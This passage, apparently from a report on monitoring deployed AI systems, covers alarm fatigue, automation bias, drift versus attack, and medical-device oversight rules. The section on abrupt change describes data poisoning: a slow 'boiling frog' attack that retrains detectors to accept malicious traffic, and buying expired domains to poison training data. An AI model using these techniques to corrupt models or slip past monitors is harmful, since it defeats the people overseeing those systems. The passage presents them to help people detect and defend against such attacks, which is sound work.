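Interviews cover fewer people than surveys, but in more detail. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who ran models in production. The engineers described data-quality alerts that were wrong so often that people began to ignore them. Most were not very worried about slow, natural drift, because they retrained their models frequently. Eighteen interviews can't give reliable percentages, but they show a reasonable habit with a hidden risk. Frequent retraining keeps a model up to date, but the model also learns any slow change in the data, whether or not the change is benign.

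Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms when there are too many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured it among primary-care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. With each additional reminder during a visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders when there was one per visit would accept about 10% when there were three. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways.

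Ignoring alarms can be sensible when the system is poor. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Epic sepsis model raised alerts for 18% of hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. If 7% of patients had sepsis, only about one in eight alerted patients would have it. A monitor that adds its own false alarms could make this problem worse.

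People can also trust a system too much. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The test included far more wrong suggestions than a working system should give, so the results show how strong deference can be, but not how many patients it harms.

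Fatigue and deference make staff reactions harder to use as a warning sign. Tired staff reject or ignore more recommendations and deferential staff accept more, so reactions can change when the system hasn't. To measure deference directly, operators can run an exercise in which analysts review a few old cases with known answers and wrong recommendations, then count how many of the mistakes the analysts catch.

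Participants in the NIST workshops said that most people ignore automatic pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. The share of unhappy answers on any given day is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate, though a rise in complaints can still be informative.

### Does an abrupt change mean an attack?

The best-known official advice on what causes an unusual pattern comes from *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It says that gradual changes are more likely to be data drift, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to mean that someone is trying to compromise the model. It gives the reason that attackers often want to affect a model quickly and significantly, but cites no data for this.

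The agencies present their rule only as likely to hold, so it would be unfair to treat a few exceptions as a refutation. Some compromises do fit it. If xAI's account is accurate, the unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions led to strange answers the same day.

But abrupt change has many innocent causes. The share of hospital patients with sepsis alerts more than doubled within three weeks when COVID-19 arrived, and the faulty chip of June 1980 made a warning screen show thousands of missiles within minutes. An ordinary software update can change a model's answers overnight. Most of the guidance's own examples of drift could also happen overnight: a feed that switches from miles to kilometres, a new type of malware, and a merger that changes who uses which files.

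The rule compares only two explanations, drift and attack. It leaves out updates and mistakes, and the unit change that it counts as drift would be a pipeline fault in the terms used here. Adding those causes makes a large difference. Suppose that 90% of compromises are abrupt and so are 30% of all other causes of alarms, and that one alarm in 200 comes from a compromise. Of 20,000 alarms, 90 would be abrupt compromises and 5,970 would be abrupt changes of other kinds. The probability of compromise after an abrupt change is then

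90 / (90 + 5,970) ≈ 1.5%

Abruptness triples the probability, but the alarm still almost certainly has another cause. All these percentages are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. The result depends most on the share of innocent changes that are abrupt. If that share were 3% instead of 30%, the probability would be about 13%.

Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on the chart's time scale. The hospitals' three-week rise would look like a jump on a monthly chart but a slope on a daily one. An analyst applying the rule should first define "abrupt", for example as a change that mostly happens within a day.

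The other half of the rule is riskier because it could lead operators to dismiss an attack. An attacker who can influence the data over a long time has good reason to go slowly, especially now that official guidance associates slow change with drift. Security researchers have studied this "boiling frog" attack. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) examined detectors that look for unusual network traffic and regularly retrain on recent data. They found that an attacker who adds a little more misleading traffic in each period can gradually train such a detector to treat that traffic as normal.

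The guidance recommends regularly updating models with current data to correct for drift. If operators mistake an attack for drift and the current data include the attacker's fabricated reports, retraining teaches the model to accept them. Operators should therefore find out where the new data came from before retraining in response to a gradual change, and then test the retrained model on older cases that they trust.

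Some attacks cause neither kind of change. The NSA warns that an attacker can, in some cases for as little as $60, buy expired web addresses that a public training dataset still points to and replace their content. If a model learned from such data before deployment, the baseline would already contain the problem. If the poisoned data arrived with a later update, the resulting change would look like an effect of that authorised release. The agencies also acknowledge that subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against.

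The abruptness of a change is probably more useful for working out when it happened than why. If the escalation rate jumped between 2 and 3 p.m. on Tuesday, operators can check what else happened in that hour, such as a software release, a new data supplier or a login from an unfamiliar place. A rise spread over six months has no such starting point, and finding its cause usually means comparing against an old frozen reference copy. The guidance also recommends checksums, digital signatures and an unalterable log of changes to the data. Unlike the shape of a graph, these directly test whether somebody altered something.

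### The 9% figure

Papers on medical AI often repeat that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, have a plan for monitoring after deployment. Dolin and colleagues state the figure for FDA-registered tools, and *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites them but gives it as a share of all FDA-approved healthcare AI models.

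The 9% figure comes from Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*. They read the public summaries of 692 devices that the FDA had authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that 62 "contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance". A study is different from a plan, and summaries may leave out things that the manufacturer does. About 63% didn't even give the number of people in the tests. The 9% therefore measures what the summaries contain. The share of devices that someone monitors could be higher, or lower if some manufacturers never carried out what they described.

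The original count may also be inexact. The preprint gives the share of summaries that report race or ethnicity as 3.6% in its results and 14.5% in its discussion, which suggests some carelessness with the figures.

More recently, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes research on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make certain planned changes to a device without a new application. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered clinical trials. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of recalls.

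| Source | What it counted | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Public summary contains a surveillance study | 62 of 692 (9.0%) |
| Eglovitch | Authorised in 2023–2025 with a change control plan | 43 of 794 (5.4%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | Linked to a registered trial by December 2025 | 34 of 1,357 (2.5%) |
| Ren and colleagues | Recalled by August 2024 | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |

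The last three rows of the table cover change plans, trials and recalls rather than continuing surveillance, so they don't update the 9% figure or show that monitoring has fallen from 9% to 2.5%. Abulibdeh and colleagues also point out that the FDA has monitoring mechanisms that aren't public, so a lack of published evidence doesn't prove a lack of oversight.

Public reports appear to miss many problems with recalled devices. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may have used a different device name, so the true gap could be smaller. Among the recalled devices with reports, the most common problem, affecting 12 devices, was that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. Unexpected output affected ten. An output monitor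 might have detected some of those ten problems, but it might not detect that people are using a normally working device for the wrong purpose.

### Legal duties to monitor

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, according to a written plan. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it as the provider's instructions describe. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the provider and suspend its use. Providers must also design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias.

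Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* explains that EU medical-device law already requires clinical follow-up in proportion to a device's risks.

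Some of the systems where a surge of alerts matters most fall outside these rules. The act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A hospital's sepsis model could therefore come under a monitoring duty that doesn't cover a missile-warning system or a bank's fraud detector, although a bank may have similar duties under financial rules.

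In the United States, medical device manufacturers must handle complaints and report serious problems to the FDA. These duties depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a model whose accuracy slips from 90% to 80% may never cause an event that anyone recognises as reportable. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* says that surveillance has focused on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths instead of continuing performance. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's public reports on AI devices often lacked data or were vague, inaccurate or misleading.

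The FDA has requested comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, including how to detect changes in inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Comments were due by 1 December 2025, according to Katten's *FDA seeks stakeholder feedback on AI-enabled medical device performance*. The request does not require anyone to monitor devices. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that companies want the agency to rely on existing quality rules, which already cover feedback, complaints and faulty products. Those rules give manufacturers a process for dealing with problems, but hospitals may not report a decline in performance that they can't notice.

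Change control plans are voluntary and could help with diagnosis as well as approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says the plans include performance requirements and certain requirements to announce changes. Eglovitch dates the FDA's final guidance on the plans to December 2024, while the Congressional Research Service lists final guidance from August 2025.

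A hospital whose alert rate jumps needs to know quickly whether the manufacturer has changed the model. Of the 43 devices with plans, 74% had a reported method for telling users about changes. Among those, Eglovitch reports, 70% used the labelling or instructions, 33% a notice in the software and 30% direct messages. Staff at some hospitals could therefore notice a change in alerts before they have read the revised manual that explains it.
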